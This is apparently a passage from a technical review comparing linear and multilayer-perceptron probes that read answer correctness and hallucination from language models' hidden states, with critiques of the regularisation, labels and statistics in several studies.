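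Adjusting too much for covariance can also hurt performance. When Lee and colleagues rescaled the hidden states so that every direction had the same variance, logistic regression's score fell from 0.952 to 0.790. The rescaling magnified directions that barely vary and contain mostly noise.

### How regularisation changes the winner

Lee and colleagues set the strength of the penalty with a number C. Training minimises

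½‖w‖² + C × (total cross-entropy)

so a smaller C keeps the weights smaller. They tried a range of values on Qwen2.5 7B and found that 0.001 worked best on all three datasets. They then compared probes on versions of the three models trained to follow instructions.

| Probe | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, C = 1 | 0.889 | 0.935 |
| MLP on 64 principal components | 0.883 | 0.938 |
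| MLP on the full hidden state | 0.908 | 0.950 |
| Logistic regression, C = 0.001 | 0.921 | 0.957 |

At both layers and on all three datasets, the MLP on the full hidden state beats logistic regression when C is 1 and loses to it when C is 0.001. At the best layer, strengthening the penalty from C = 1 to C = 0.001 improves logistic regression by 0.022, which is more than the MLP's lead of 0.015 at C = 1. A paper that reported only the C = 1 result could present that lead as evidence that correctness has a nonlinear component.

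Reducing the MLP's inputs to 64 principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most, lowers its score by 0.012 at the best layer and 0.025 at the last. Those directions need not be the ones that separate right from wrong answers.

The penalty has such a large effect because the hidden states have many activations relative to the number of training examples. With TruthfulQA, each probe trained on about 3,300 examples, and each hidden state has 3,584 or 4,096 activations, so a linear probe can fit the training labels perfectly. Without a penalty, training can keep reducing the loss by making the weights larger, so the final probe depends on when training stops.

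The size of the penalty's benefit on the original models is less certain. Lee and colleagues report an average of 0.928 for logistic regression without a penalty in their main analysis, but 0.950 in a separate experiment on the same nine combinations. They do not explain the difference. If the second figure is right, the penalty made almost no difference on these models.

The final ranking may also slightly underrate the MLP. Lee and colleagues tuned the penalty for logistic regression but describe no similar tuning for the MLP, and better tuning might close the remaining gap of 0.007.

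### What removing the mean difference can show

Lee and colleagues argue that the difference between the class means is necessary for detection. To test this, they removed that difference from the hidden states and trained logistic regression on what remained. The AUROC fell to 0.499.

This result follows from the mathematics and would occur on any dataset. Let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference between the class means and let u be δ scaled to length 1. Removing that direction turns each hidden state h into

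h′ = h − (h · u)u

and the difference between the new means is

δ − (δ · u)u = δ − δ = 0

They calculated δ from the training data, so the two classes have exactly equal means in that data. As shown earlier, the best logistic regression then has zero weights and an AUROC of 0.5, whatever else the hidden states contain. In a second version, they subtracted each class's own mean from its examples and got an AUROC of 0.503, for the same reason.

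A nonlinear probe could still succeed after the removal, for instance by using an activation that has the same average in both classes but varies more for incorrect answers, as in the earlier example with two bell curves. Training an MLP on what remains would test this, but neither the paper nor its appendices report that experiment.

On the full hidden states, an MLP ties with logistic regression, so the linear signal is enough for prediction. But the hidden states might also contain the same information in nonlinear form, in which case the mean difference would be sufficient but not necessary.

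Lee and colleagues also compared the covariance matrices of the two classes on TruthfulQA. They listed the 20 largest eigenvalues of each matrix, which are the variances along its main directions, and found correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between the lists. They conclude that the signal is a difference in means and not in covariance. But both lists are sorted from largest to smallest, so a high correlation is expected. The correlation would be 1 even if one class had twice the variance of the other in every direction.

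Eigenvalues also don't record the directions of their eigenvectors. Suppose two activations average zero in both classes. For correct answers, the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 1, and for incorrect answers the two are swapped. Both classes have the same eigenvalues, but the rule "correct if the first is further from zero than the second" is right 70% of the time.

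The paper also states that none of twelve more complex alternatives beat penalised logistic regression. Most of these change the input and then apply logistic regression. For example, one finds the 20 directions in which the classes' covariances differ most, but a linear classifier on those directions cannot use a difference in spread. Only two of the twelve descriptions mention an MLP, and both probes also differ from logistic regression in other ways. The direct comparison with the 256-unit MLP is much better evidence about depth.

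### Comparisons on smaller datasets

Aiersilan's results also show almost no benefit from depth in AUROC. The study used instruction-following versions of the same three models, stored at four bits per weight to fit on an 8 GB graphics card. The MLP had two hidden layers, of 256 and 64 units. Each number below is the MLP's score minus the linear probe's, with accuracy measured at a cutoff of 0.5.

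| Dataset | AUROC: Llama, Mistral, Qwen | Accuracy in points: Llama, Mistral, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.000, +0.004, +0.010 | −1.2, +2.1, +2.5 |
| HaluEval | 0.000, 0.000, +0.001 | −0.8, +0.4, −0.4 |
| FEVER | −0.002, −0.001, +0.006 | +0.5, 0.0, +3.3 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.000, +0.001, 0.000 | +5.5, +6.2, +2.9 |

The differences in accuracy are larger than those in AUROC, mostly because of the cutoff. On the synthetic facts, the linear probe for Llama had an AUROC that rounds to 1.00 but an accuracy of only 93.3%. It ranked nearly every true statement above every false one, so a different cutoff would have made it almost perfectly accurate.

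Short training may explain the badly placed cutoff. Aiersilan trained each probe on about 280 examples in batches of 128, for 30 passes through the data, or about 90 updates. With the chosen optimiser and learning rate, each update changes a weight by roughly 0.001 at most, so the linear probe's constant could have moved only about 0.09 from its starting value. An MLP can change its output faster because it adjusts several layers at once.

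These results cannot rule out a modest benefit from depth. Each dataset had 400 examples, only 80 of them for testing, so the sampling error of an AUROC near 0.91 is about 0.03. Aiersilan also picked, for each probe, the layer that scored best on held-out data, which tends to raise both probes' scores.

Repeated statements may also affect the synthetic results. Aiersilan describes making two statements from each of 78 facts, which gives 156, but the dataset has 400. Unless the generator used several wordings, many statements must appear more than once, probably in both the training and test data. A probe could then do well by memorizing them.

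Two other comparisons reached similar conclusions. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe on true and false statements. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which is trained to separate the classes by the widest margin, were the most accurate. The MLP was less accurate, but without details of its tuning, we can't rule out that it was poorly trained.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* tested four models on medical exam questions and describes its MLP's gain as not meaningful. It kept the right and wrong answers to each question on the same side of the split, which prevents the overlap that may have affected the other results. Its logistic regression used C = 1, the setting at which the MLP won in Lee and colleagues' comparison, so even a small gain for the MLP would be hard to interpret.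 However, the same C is a relatively stronger penalty here because there were only 800 training examples.

In that medical study, difference of means did as well as logistic regression, but in Lee and colleagues' results it was far behind. The amount of data may explain this difference, since cancelling noise requires enough examples to learn how activations vary together. Lee and colleagues found that with 200 examples or fewer, a probe limited to three directions did better than logistic regression on the full hidden state, but with 500 or more it did worse.

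### Choosing among options in medical images

In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) gave vision-language models a medical image, a question and a list of options, and trained probes to predict which option was right. The probes read one hidden state per question instead of one per answer.

This loses the main advantage of pairing, because a probe can learn which answers tend to go with which questions. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones and retrained the linear probes, accuracy on two of their datasets was still 67% to 68%, compared with 75% to 84% with the real images.

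They report results for a small MLP on two models, averaged over three datasets.

| Model | Probe | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Linear | 81.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | MLP | 80.9 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Linear | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | MLP | 81.6 | 71.3 |

The changes in accuracy are well within the sampling error of about 1.2 points, but macro-F1 fell by 4.8 points for Llama and 11.0 for Qwen. For each possible answer, F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are correct) and recall (the share of cases with that answer that the probe identifies). Macro-F1 is the average of these F1 scores, so rare answers count as much as common ones.

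Accuracy can hide large differences of this kind. Suppose 90 of 100 questions have the answer A and 10 have the answer C. A probe that always predicts A is right 90% of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.47. Another probe that gets 85 of the A questions and 5 of the C questions right has the same accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.72.

Something similar may have happened here, since most of the questions were yes-or-no and other answers were rare. Nourbakhsh and colleagues do not discuss the fall in F1 or break the results down by answer. They chose the linear probe's penalty by cross-validation but give no size or penalty for the MLP, so poor tuning could also explain the fall in F1. The unchanged accuracy is consistent with their conclusion that the relevant knowledge is largely linearly separable, but the lower F1 suggests that this MLP was worse at some answers.

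### Whether the direction carries over

A probe that works on supplied answers may have learned how a particular dataset was made. Lee and colleagues compared the mean-difference directions from their three datasets using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions from different datasets had an average similarity of 0.12, while directions from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had a similarity of 0.85.

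They interpret this as a sign that different types of hallucination have different directions. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and a way of producing wrong answers, so a direction that reflected the dataset's construction would give the same pattern.

In a small experiment, they also tested whether the direction affects a model's answers. They added different amounts of it to layer 18 of Qwen2.5 7B while the model answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, and accuracy varied by 5.8 percentage points across the range. Ten random directions had no consistent effect. Adding the weights of the logistic regression changed accuracy by only about 0.5 points, even though they predict correctness much better.

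A second small experiment tested the mean-difference direction on 817 TruthfulQA answers that the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5 7B wrote itself. Of these, 447 were factual and 370 were hallucinated. The best linear probe for this model had an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers. The mean-difference direction learned from supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the generated ones, which is no better than guessing given the sample size. Its cosine similarity with the mean-difference direction for the generated answers was −0.095.

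One possible reason is that a model processes a supplied wrong answer as text that conflicts with what it would have written, whereas its own wrong answer is text to which it gave a high probability. Differences in probability cannot be the whole explanation, because the probability the models gave to the supplied text had an average AUROC of only 0.533.

The experiment transferred only one direction. Lee and colleagues did not report training a linear probe and an MLP on the generated answers, so the experiment does not show which would do better on those answers. They limit their conclusions about linearity to supplied answers. Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on answers the model had written and reached a different conclusion about depth.

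## Comparisons on answers the model wrote itself

A probe in a working product is mostly used on answers the language model has just written. In two papers that compared linear and MLP probes on such answers, the MLP probes clearly did better.

### An MLP's lead on trivia questions

Bhandari and colleagues tested three small instruction-following models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B) on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with reference answers. The probe read the hidden state at the word "True" or "False" appended to each answer and predicted whether that verdict was correct.

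The training set had 643,188 examples for Gemma and about 1.22 million for each of the other two models. Lee and colleagues trained on about 3,300 examples for TruthfulQA. The MLP had three hidden layers of 256, 64 and 32 units, for a total of 608,641 parameters for Gemma. It therefore had more training examples than weights, which is unusual among these comparisons. The linear probes were logistic regression, difference of means and LDA. Each probe used the layer where it scored best on validation data. LDA was the best linear probe for all three models.

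| Model | LDA, test AUROC | MLP, test AUROC | MLP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.711 | 0.759 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.076 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.632 | 0.732 | 0.100 |

The test sets had 5,248 to 6,248 examples, so each score has a sampling error of about 0.01. The MLP also beat every linear probe at every layer tested, from the tenth onward, so the choice of layer doesn't explain its lead.

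Poor covariance estimates don't explain it either. Fitting LDA on all the training data instead of a random 20,000 examples raised its test AUROC by 0.054 for Llama and 0.033 for Qwen, so too little data hurts LDA. Bhandari and colleagues then tried 15 strengths of shrinkage on the full data and kept the one that did best in validation. This added 0.007 for Llama and less than 0.001 for the other two models. The training examples all come from 20,000 questions, so they are less independent than their number suggests, but if that had made the covariance estimates poor, shrinkage should have helped more.

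Unequal tuning is harder to rule out as an explanation. Bhandari and colleagues searched 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each MLP, but kept the logistic regression penalty fixed at C = 1. That penalty was probably harmless, because C multiplies the cross-entropy summed over hundreds of thousands of examples, which makes the penalty tiny by comparison. But logistic regression scored 0.031 to 0.044 below LDA on validation data, which is odd because both probes fit a weighted sum and had plenty of data. Its training may have reached the 2,000-step limit before converging. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, well-regularised logistic regression beat shrinkage LDA by 0.032, so a better-trained version might close part of the gap here.

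### The four-class labels

The labels may give the MLP an advantage because they follow the exclusive-or pattern described earlier. Each answer appears twice, once with each word, which gives four classes.

| Answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "True" | 1 |
| Correct | "False" | 0 |
| Wrong | "True" | 0 |
| Wrong | "False" | 1 |

Bhandari and colleagues chose these labels to remove shortcuts such as answer length. If 70% of correct answers are short but only 30% of wrong ones are, a probe that calls short answers correct and long ones wrong is right 70% of the time on plain correctness labels. On the new labels, each short answer appears once with label 1 and once with label 0, so a probe that uses only length is right half the time.

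However, length combined with the appended word is still a shortcut. A probe that predicts 1 for a short answer followed by "True" or a long one followed by "False" is again right 70% of the time. No weighted sum of length and word can express that rule, so the scheme prevents a linear probe from using the shortcut unless the language model has already combined the two. An MLP can still use it.

Question difficulty can work in the same way. For the Gemma test set, Bhandari and colleagues kept at most one correct and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 questions, which left 2,624 answers. About 1,376 questions must therefore have contributed only one answer, because Gemma got them right every time or wrong every time. An MLP that recognised hard questions could predict "wrong" for those and check that against the appended word. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the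 MLP may "implicitly perform an XOR-like operation", which would leave it open to such shortcuts.

### What a linear probe can read from these labels

A little algebra shows how much the labels handicap a linear probe. Let s be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let u be +1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The label is 1 when su = +1. Suppose the hidden state at the appended word is

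h = m + s·a + u·b + su·d + noise

Here m is the overall average, a is the direction for correctness, b is the direction for the appended word, and d is the direction for whether the two agree. The noise averages zero in each of the four classes. The mean of the two classes labelled 1 is

½[(m + a + b + d) + (m − a − b + d)] = m + d

and the mean of the two labelled 0 is

½[(m + a − b − d) + (m − a + b − d)] = m − d

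The class means differ by 2d, which doesn't include a or b. If the language model stores correctness and the appended word only as separate directions, d is zero and the means are equal. As shown earlier, the best logistic regression then has an AUROC of 0.5, however clearly correct and incorrect answers separate along a.

An MLP can also use the direction a, by scoring correctness along it and reversing the score when the appended word is "False". The word should be easy to read from the hidden state, since the hidden state comes from that word. The MLP can therefore make a comparison that the linear probe needs the language model to have made already.

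Some of the MLP's lead may therefore come from the labels rather than from how the models store correctness. Bhandari and colleagues did not test this inference. LDA did score well above 0.5 for all three models, so d isn't zero, and the models had computed some of the agreement themselves.

The scores on plain labels fit this account only for Gemma. Bhandari and colleagues also trained MLPs to predict correctness directly from the last token of the answer, with nothing appended. If such a probe's scores for right and wrong answers are mirror images around zero, flipping the sign of the score after "False" gives the same AUROC on the agreement task. Gemma's two MLPs had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.769 on plain labels and 0.759 on agreement. Llama's scored 0.752 on plain labels and 0.687 on agreement. Qwen's scored lower on plain labels (0.615) than on agreement (0.732), though its plain-label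 test had only 1,184 examples, from a subset of the questions.

Bhandari and colleagues also took the probes trained at the appended word and tested them on hidden states from the end of the answer, with no word appended. Gemma's MLP reached 0.703, compared with 0.639 for logistic regression and 0.587 for LDA. The MLPs for Llama and Qwen did not do significantly better than guessing. Those failures would be expected if the MLPs had learned to compare the answer's correctness with the appended word, which is missing in this test. They could also have other causes, since hidden states at different kinds of token differ in many other ways, and the linear probes mostly failed on these two models too.

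### Whether language models compute the agreement themselves

The size of d determines how much the labels handicap a linear probe, and research on exclusive-or in other settings has had mixed results. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a test on artificial data in which two binary inputs were stored as separate directions in a vector of 64 numbers. A linear probe predicted whether the inputs matched with 50.1% accuracy, while a quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of numbers, was always right. Exclusive-or tasks in two language models also required a quadratic probe at every layer tested.

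Yet the online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* covers experiments in which linear probes could read exclusive-ors that a model had no obvious reason to compute, such as whether exactly one of "true" and "banana" was present. One participant suggests that a model may store a feature slightly differently depending on which other features are present. If that difference is consistent, it would be a small d, which a linear probe could detect.

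A small d creates a problem for regularisation. *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses a toy network in which a linear readout can recover either one input or the exclusive-or of two. The largest weight is 4 for the single input and 13.3 for the exclusive-or, so a penalty on large weights favours the single input. The strong penalty that made logistic regression perform best on supplied answers could hurt it on labels like these.

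Negation is a closer parallel, because "not" reverses the truth of a sentence much as an appended "False" reverses the verdict on an answer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a general truth direction from one that classifies affirmative sentences correctly and negated ones backwards. At layer 7, the second direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction was dominant. Given enough layers, a model can evidently combine a fact with a "not" and store the result linearly. It is less clear whether it does this equally well for a single word appended to a finished answer.

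*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses a calculation that would settle how large d is. It takes the difference between true and false affirmative sentences and the same difference for negated ones. The sum of the two gives the general direction, and subtracting one from the other gives the direction that depends on negation. For Bhandari and colleagues' data, the two differences would be

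(correct, "True") − (wrong, "True") = 2a + 2d

(wrong, "False") − (correct, "False") = −2a + 2d

Their sum is 4d, and the first minus the second is 4a. If a separated the classes much better than d, a linear probe on the agreement labels would miss most of the available signal.

### Results on plain labels

Bhandari and colleagues trained both linear probes and MLPs on plain correctness labels, using the last token of the answer. They plot the validation scores for each layer in an appendix but give numbers only for the MLPs. For Llama and Qwen, the LDA in those plots was trained on only 20,000 examples, which had lowered its score on the agreement labels by 0.054 and 0.033, respectively. A gap between the curves would therefore not fairly measure what depth adds.

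The exclusive-or is easy to remove because whoever runs the probe chooses the appended word, so the probe does not have to infer it. If the word is always "True", the label is whether the answer is correct, and the hidden state still comes from the same position. Training one linear probe on the "True" examples and another on the "False" examples would remove the exclusive-or from the full dataset. If that pair matched the MLP, the MLP's lead would be due to the exclusive-or in the labels. Bhandari and colleagues have published their code and the models' answers, so the test would not require new ones.

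The agreement labels may still be useful. Probes trained on them did better than probes trained on plain labels in five of six tests on other datasets, although the two kinds of probe also read different tokens.

### How many directions the MLP uses

Bhandari and colleagues also examined how many directions the signal occupies in Gemma. They used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the training states are largest, kept only the first k, and retrained the MLP on the states' components along them.

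| Directions kept | TriviaQA test AUROC |
|---|---|
| 2,304 (all) | 0.759 |
| 256 | 0.744 |
| 64 | 0.719 |
| 32 | 0.713 |
| 16 | 0.688 |
| 2 | 0.585 |

On TriviaQA, 64 directions preserved 85% of the AUROC above 0.5. On PopQA, which has questions about obscure subjects and was not used in training, 256 directions preserved the score, but 16 did no better than guessing. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that testing on familiar data can overstate how much transferable signal a few directions preserve.

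The experiment is less informative about depth. LDA reads a single direction and scores 0.711, almost the same as the MLP on 32 directions. The AUROC falls as k shrinks partly because the directions along which hidden states are largest need not be those that separate the labels, a problem that also limited Lee and colleagues' MLP on 64 principal components. Testing whether nonlinearity matters within the reduced space would require training linear probes on the same k directions, but Bhandari and colleagues report only MLPs.

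### Single tokens in long answers

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) scored individual tokens instead of whole answers. It used data from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). Obeso and colleagues asked models for long answers full of specific names, dates and citations, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web to decide whether each detail was supported. Each token in a detail received that detail's label. The labels are noisy, since when Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in texts based on Wikipedia, this procedure caught 81% of them and also flagged 16% of the details they had left alone.

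Liang and Wang attached a linear probe and an MLP probe to Qwen2.5 7B. They report AUC (also called AUROC) and recall at a 10% false positive rate, which is the share of hallucinated tokens a probe catches when its cutoff wrongly flags 10% of the tokens that are not hallucinated.

| Dataset | AUC: linear, MLP | Recall: linear, MLP |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902, 0.953 | 0.689, 0.702 |
| LongFact, augmented | 0.889, 0.940 | 0.610, 0.640 |
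| HealthBench | 0.965, 0.955 | 0.735, 0.770 |
| TriviaQA | 0.834, 0.922 | 0.173, 0.689 |

Only the two LongFact sets contain Qwen's own writing. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers for TriviaQA and HealthBench, a set of medical questions, so Qwen was apparently processing another model's text in those rows.

The AUC figures have a more serious problem. Liang and Wang also list each probe's accuracy, and in all eight cases it equals the AUC to four decimal places. The two measure different things and could hardly coincide every time. Precision and recall at the probe's cutoff help show which one the numbers are, because together with accuracy they determine the share of tokens that are hallucinated:

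share = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

On HealthBench, treating the repeated number as accuracy gives a share of 2.94% from the linear probe's results and 2.93% from the MLP's. Both probes read the same tokens, so the shares should match, and their close agreement suggests that the numbers are accuracies. A probe that never flagged anything would then be right about 97.1% of the time, more often than either probe. But on LongFact the same calculation gives 18% and 9%, so if those numbers are accuracies too, at least one entry in the rows is wrong.

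The reported AUC lead of 0.051 on LongFact is therefore weak evidence that the MLP ranks tokens better. Recall at a fixed false positive rate does measure ranking, and by that measure the MLP leads by only 0.013 to 0.035 on three of the datasets, with no error bars. The large gain on TriviaQA needs checking, because the MLP's recall there, 0.6891, is identical to the linear probe's recall on LongFact.

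### Loss, layer and adapters

Even if the scores were reliable, it would be hard to attribute the MLP's lead to its extra layers. Liang and Wang designed a four-part loss for the MLP, but they don't state which loss the linear probe used. The first part concentrates training on difficult tokens, the second scores whole spans of text, the third discourages high outputs on too many tokens, and the fourth keeps the language model's predictions close to the original ones. Removing the third part alone lowered the MLP's AUC by 0.057, more than its lead over the linear probe on LongFact, and removing the first lowered it by 0.372. If the linear probe had a simpler loss, that could account for the whole difference between the two probes.

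The layer each probe used is also unclear. Liang and Wang place a probe about 95% of the way through the model by default, but they describe an automatic search for the best layer and don't say whether they used it for both probes.

The hidden states may also have differed. Liang and Wang say they froze the language model, yet they describe the fourth part of the loss as a constraint on a "probe model with LoRA adapters". LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, adds a small trainable correction BA to a weight matrix W. The layer then computes with W + BA, so the hidden states change even though the original weights stay fixed.

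Two of the paper's results indicate that something in the model was changing. The model's loss at predicting text falls faster with the MLP than with the linear probe, whereas a frozen model would have the same loss throughout. Removing the fourth term of the training loss also lowered AUC by 0.023. In a frozen model, that term would have no effect, because the predictions would never move from the original ones.

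Adapters make it harder to isolate the effect of a probe's depth. They sit in the model's nonlinear layers, so a linear probe trained with them is no longer a linear function of the original hidden state. When Obeso and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on LongFact, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.838 on the frozen model and 0.895 with adapters. This gain of 0.057 is slightly larger than the lead that Liang and Wang attribute to the MLP. Obeso and colleagues scored whole details instead of single tokens, so the absolute figures aren't comparable, but adapters alone can evidently produce a difference of this size.

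### Setting, labels, data or tuning

Lee and colleagues responded to Liang and Wang's result before Bhandari and colleagues published theirs. They see no contradiction with their own finding that logistic regression and an MLP tied, because they classified whole answers supplied by the experimenter, while Liang and Wang classified tokens in free-form text. In Lee and colleagues' pilot experiment, a direction learned from supplied answers failed on generated ones, which shows that the setting matters. But the signal could have a different direction in generated answers and still be linear, so the pilot doesn't explain why an MLP would do better than a linear probe.

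Detecting a model's own errors might require a nonlinear probe if the errors arise in several ways, though neither paper tests this. For example, a model may confuse two similar names in one answer and invent a date in another, and each kind of error could have its own direction in the hidden states.

The size of the language model probably doesn't explain Bhandari and colleagues' results. Lee and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B on supplied answers, and logistic regression scored between 0.922 and 0.960 on all three of their datasets. With the same two models, LDA scored 0.610 and 0.632 on generated answers with agreement labels. The second task was much harder for a linear probe, but the questions, the labels and the source of the answers had all changed.

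The amount of training data could matter too. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares linear probes with two-layer MLPs at identifying the misconception or concept involved in a question, which is a different target from correctness. With 565 examples, the MLP had a lower macro-F1 in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another dataset, with 15,384 examples, its macro-F1 was higher in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032. But Lee and colleagues had 20,000 examples from HaluEval, and their MLP still scored 0.001 lower than logistic regression with every model. More data may help an MLP find a nonlinear pattern if one exists.

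An experiment could separate these explanations by using one frozen model and one set of questions and changing a single condition at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Always append "True", so that the label is plain correctness | The MLP's lead disappears |
| Setting | Compare supplied and generated answers with the same labels and amount of data | The MLP leads only on generated answers |
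| Data size | Train on anything from 500 to 500,000 examples in both settings | The lead grows with the data in both |
| Tuning | Give both probes the same loss, layers and number of trials | The lead shrinks |

More than one explanation could be right. The test of labels should come first, because it needs the fewest resources and because, if the multilayer perceptron still beat the linear probe, the result would be the best evidence so far that reading correctness from a model's own answers requires a nonlinear probe.

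## Comparisons before an answer and during long reasoning

The probes described so far mostly read a hidden state at the end of a finished answer. Researchers also probe models partway through a long chain of reasoning, or before the model has written anything. At those points the outcome partly depends on text the model hasn't written yet, and the useful information may be spread over thousands of tokens. Either could make a linear probe less adequate.

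### Intermediate answers

A reasoning model often reaches several candidate answers before it settles on one, and Zhang and colleagues trained probes to judge each candidate. They used six reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, three sets of mathematics problems and one set of logic puzzles. They split each chain of reasoning into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check", which tends to mark a change of approach. They then used a second model to look for an answer in each chunk, and merged any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. For each final chunk, the probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the final token, and the label was whether the chunk's answer was correct. For most models, fewer than 1,000 questions produced between 4,181 and 9,030 training chunks.

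Zhang and colleagues then searched over three learning rates, eight class weights, three strengths of weight decay (a form of regularisation) and three hidden layer sizes (0, 16 or 32 units, where 0 gives a linear probe), for a total of 216 settings for each of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. They ranked the settings by validation accuracy, took the ten best and kept the one with the fewest hidden units. The selected probe was linear in 15 cases, had 16 hidden units in eight and had 32 in one. They take this as a sign that correctness is linearly encoded.

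The procedure favours small probes, however. A linear probe in tenth place beats an MLP in first, so the 15 cases need not be cases where the linear probe scored higher. The nine other cases are more informative, because in each of them all ten of the best settings had a hidden layer. Only 72 of the 216 settings are linear. If the hidden layer made no difference and the ranking were pure chance, the probability of ten MLPs at the top would be

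(144/216) × (143/215) × … × (135/207) = 0.016

and the procedure would choose a linear probe about 98% of the time.

This calculation makes the result look more surprising than it is, because settings that differ only in weight decay probably give almost the same accuracy. If such settings always tied, the top ten would come from only four groups of three, and the chance that none was linear would be 0.19. At that rate, we would expect four or five MLPs out of 24, still fewer than the nine observed. The counts therefore slightly favor the MLP.

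The validation data may explain this tendency. Zhang and colleagues appear to have divided the chunks at random rather than by question, which probably helps the probes with more weights. They don't report scores for the probes they rejected, and with roughly 840 to 1,800 validation chunks, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1 percentage point. The safest conclusion is that a linear probe came close to the best in most cases. The search results also don't show how larger networks would perform. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a 16-unit MLP has 65,569 parameters, about a sixteenth as many as one with 256 units.

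Zhang and colleagues also tested, on one model, whether they could predict if the next intermediate answer would be right before the model reached it. Accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway through and 79% at the end. These accuracies are hard to judge alone because about 77% of the training chunks ended in a right answer, but AUROC also rose toward the end of the chunk. Zhang and colleagues did not compare probe depths at the earlier positions.

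### Before the model starts to write

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* compares linear and MLP probes at an even earlier point, using a hidden state from one of the fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The linear probe is logistic regression, and the MLP has one hidden layer of 256 units. The researchers used validation data to choose each probe's layer, token and penalty strength, so the two probes were tuned more evenly than in most of the comparisons above.

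The researchers also compared the probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that can reason at low, medium or high effort. They sampled five answers to each question and labelled the question 1 if the most common answer was right. At high effort, the MLP had an average AUROC of 0.76 and the linear probe 0.64 across three sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and AIME 2025 (a harder competition). The researchers suggest that longer reasoning preserves the signal but makes it less linearly separable.

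The scores for the separate datasets give a different picture.

| Dataset | Low effort: linear, MLP | Medium effort: linear, MLP | High effort: linear, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848, 0.831 | 0.842, 0.825 | 0.855, 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 0.767, 0.763 | 0.660, 0.691 | 0.680, 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731, 0.769 | 0.600, 0.504 | 0.375, 0.858 |
| Average | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.70, 0.67 | 0.64, 0.76 |

(The paper prints the MLP's medium-effort score on MATH as 0.25. This is probably a misprint for 0.825, which reproduces the reported average.)

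At high effort, the linear probe did better on MATH and GSM8K, and the MLP's lead comes entirely from AIME 2025. The model answered 28 of that test's 30 questions correctly, so each AUROC is based on only 28 × 2 = 56 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The linear probe ordered 21 of these pairs correctly and the MLP ordered 48. This difference depends entirely on where each probe ranked the two questions the model got wrong.

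For a probe that guesses, the standard deviation of AUROC with m right cases and n wrong ones is

√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)]

With 28 correct answers and 2 failures, the standard deviation of a guessing probe's AUROC is 0.21, so it would often score as low as 0.375. A separate table in the same paper gives a linear probe's AUROC on these questions as 0.286, which means it ranked 16 of the 56 pairs correctly. The training data also had few failures. At high effort the model got about 96% of earlier AIME problems right, which leaves roughly 22 failures among the 598 training questions.

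The other two test sets are much larger: MATH has 5,000 questions and GSM8K has 1,319. Sampling error is about 0.01 for MATH and about 0.03 for GSM8K. At high effort, the linear probe averages 0.77 across these two sets and the MLP averages 0.72.

### Whether longer reasoning hides the signal

If longer reasoning made success less linearly readable, the linear probe's score should fall as effort rises while the MLP's stays steady. On MATH, the largest test set, the linear score barely changed. It fell on GSM8K and on a fourth test set, drawn from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), where it went from 0.793 at low effort to 0.691 at high effort.

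A fall alone doesn't show that the signal has become nonlinear. The researchers also trained a baseline that used only the words of the question, and its AUROC on AMC fell from 0.692 to 0.625. Success seems to have become harder to predict in general, perhaps because the few remaining failures owed more to chance. With 2,975 test questions, AMC would be a good test of whether an MLP recovers what the linear probe lost, but the paper reports the same AMC scores for both probes, to three decimal places, at all three levels of effort. One row is probably a copy of the other.

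The researchers made a usable comparison on AMC by training both probes to predict a different label, the share of a question's sampled answers that were right. They scored the probes with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the questions in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are unrelated to it.

| Effort | Linear probe | MLP | Words of the question | Length of the question |
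|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| High | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

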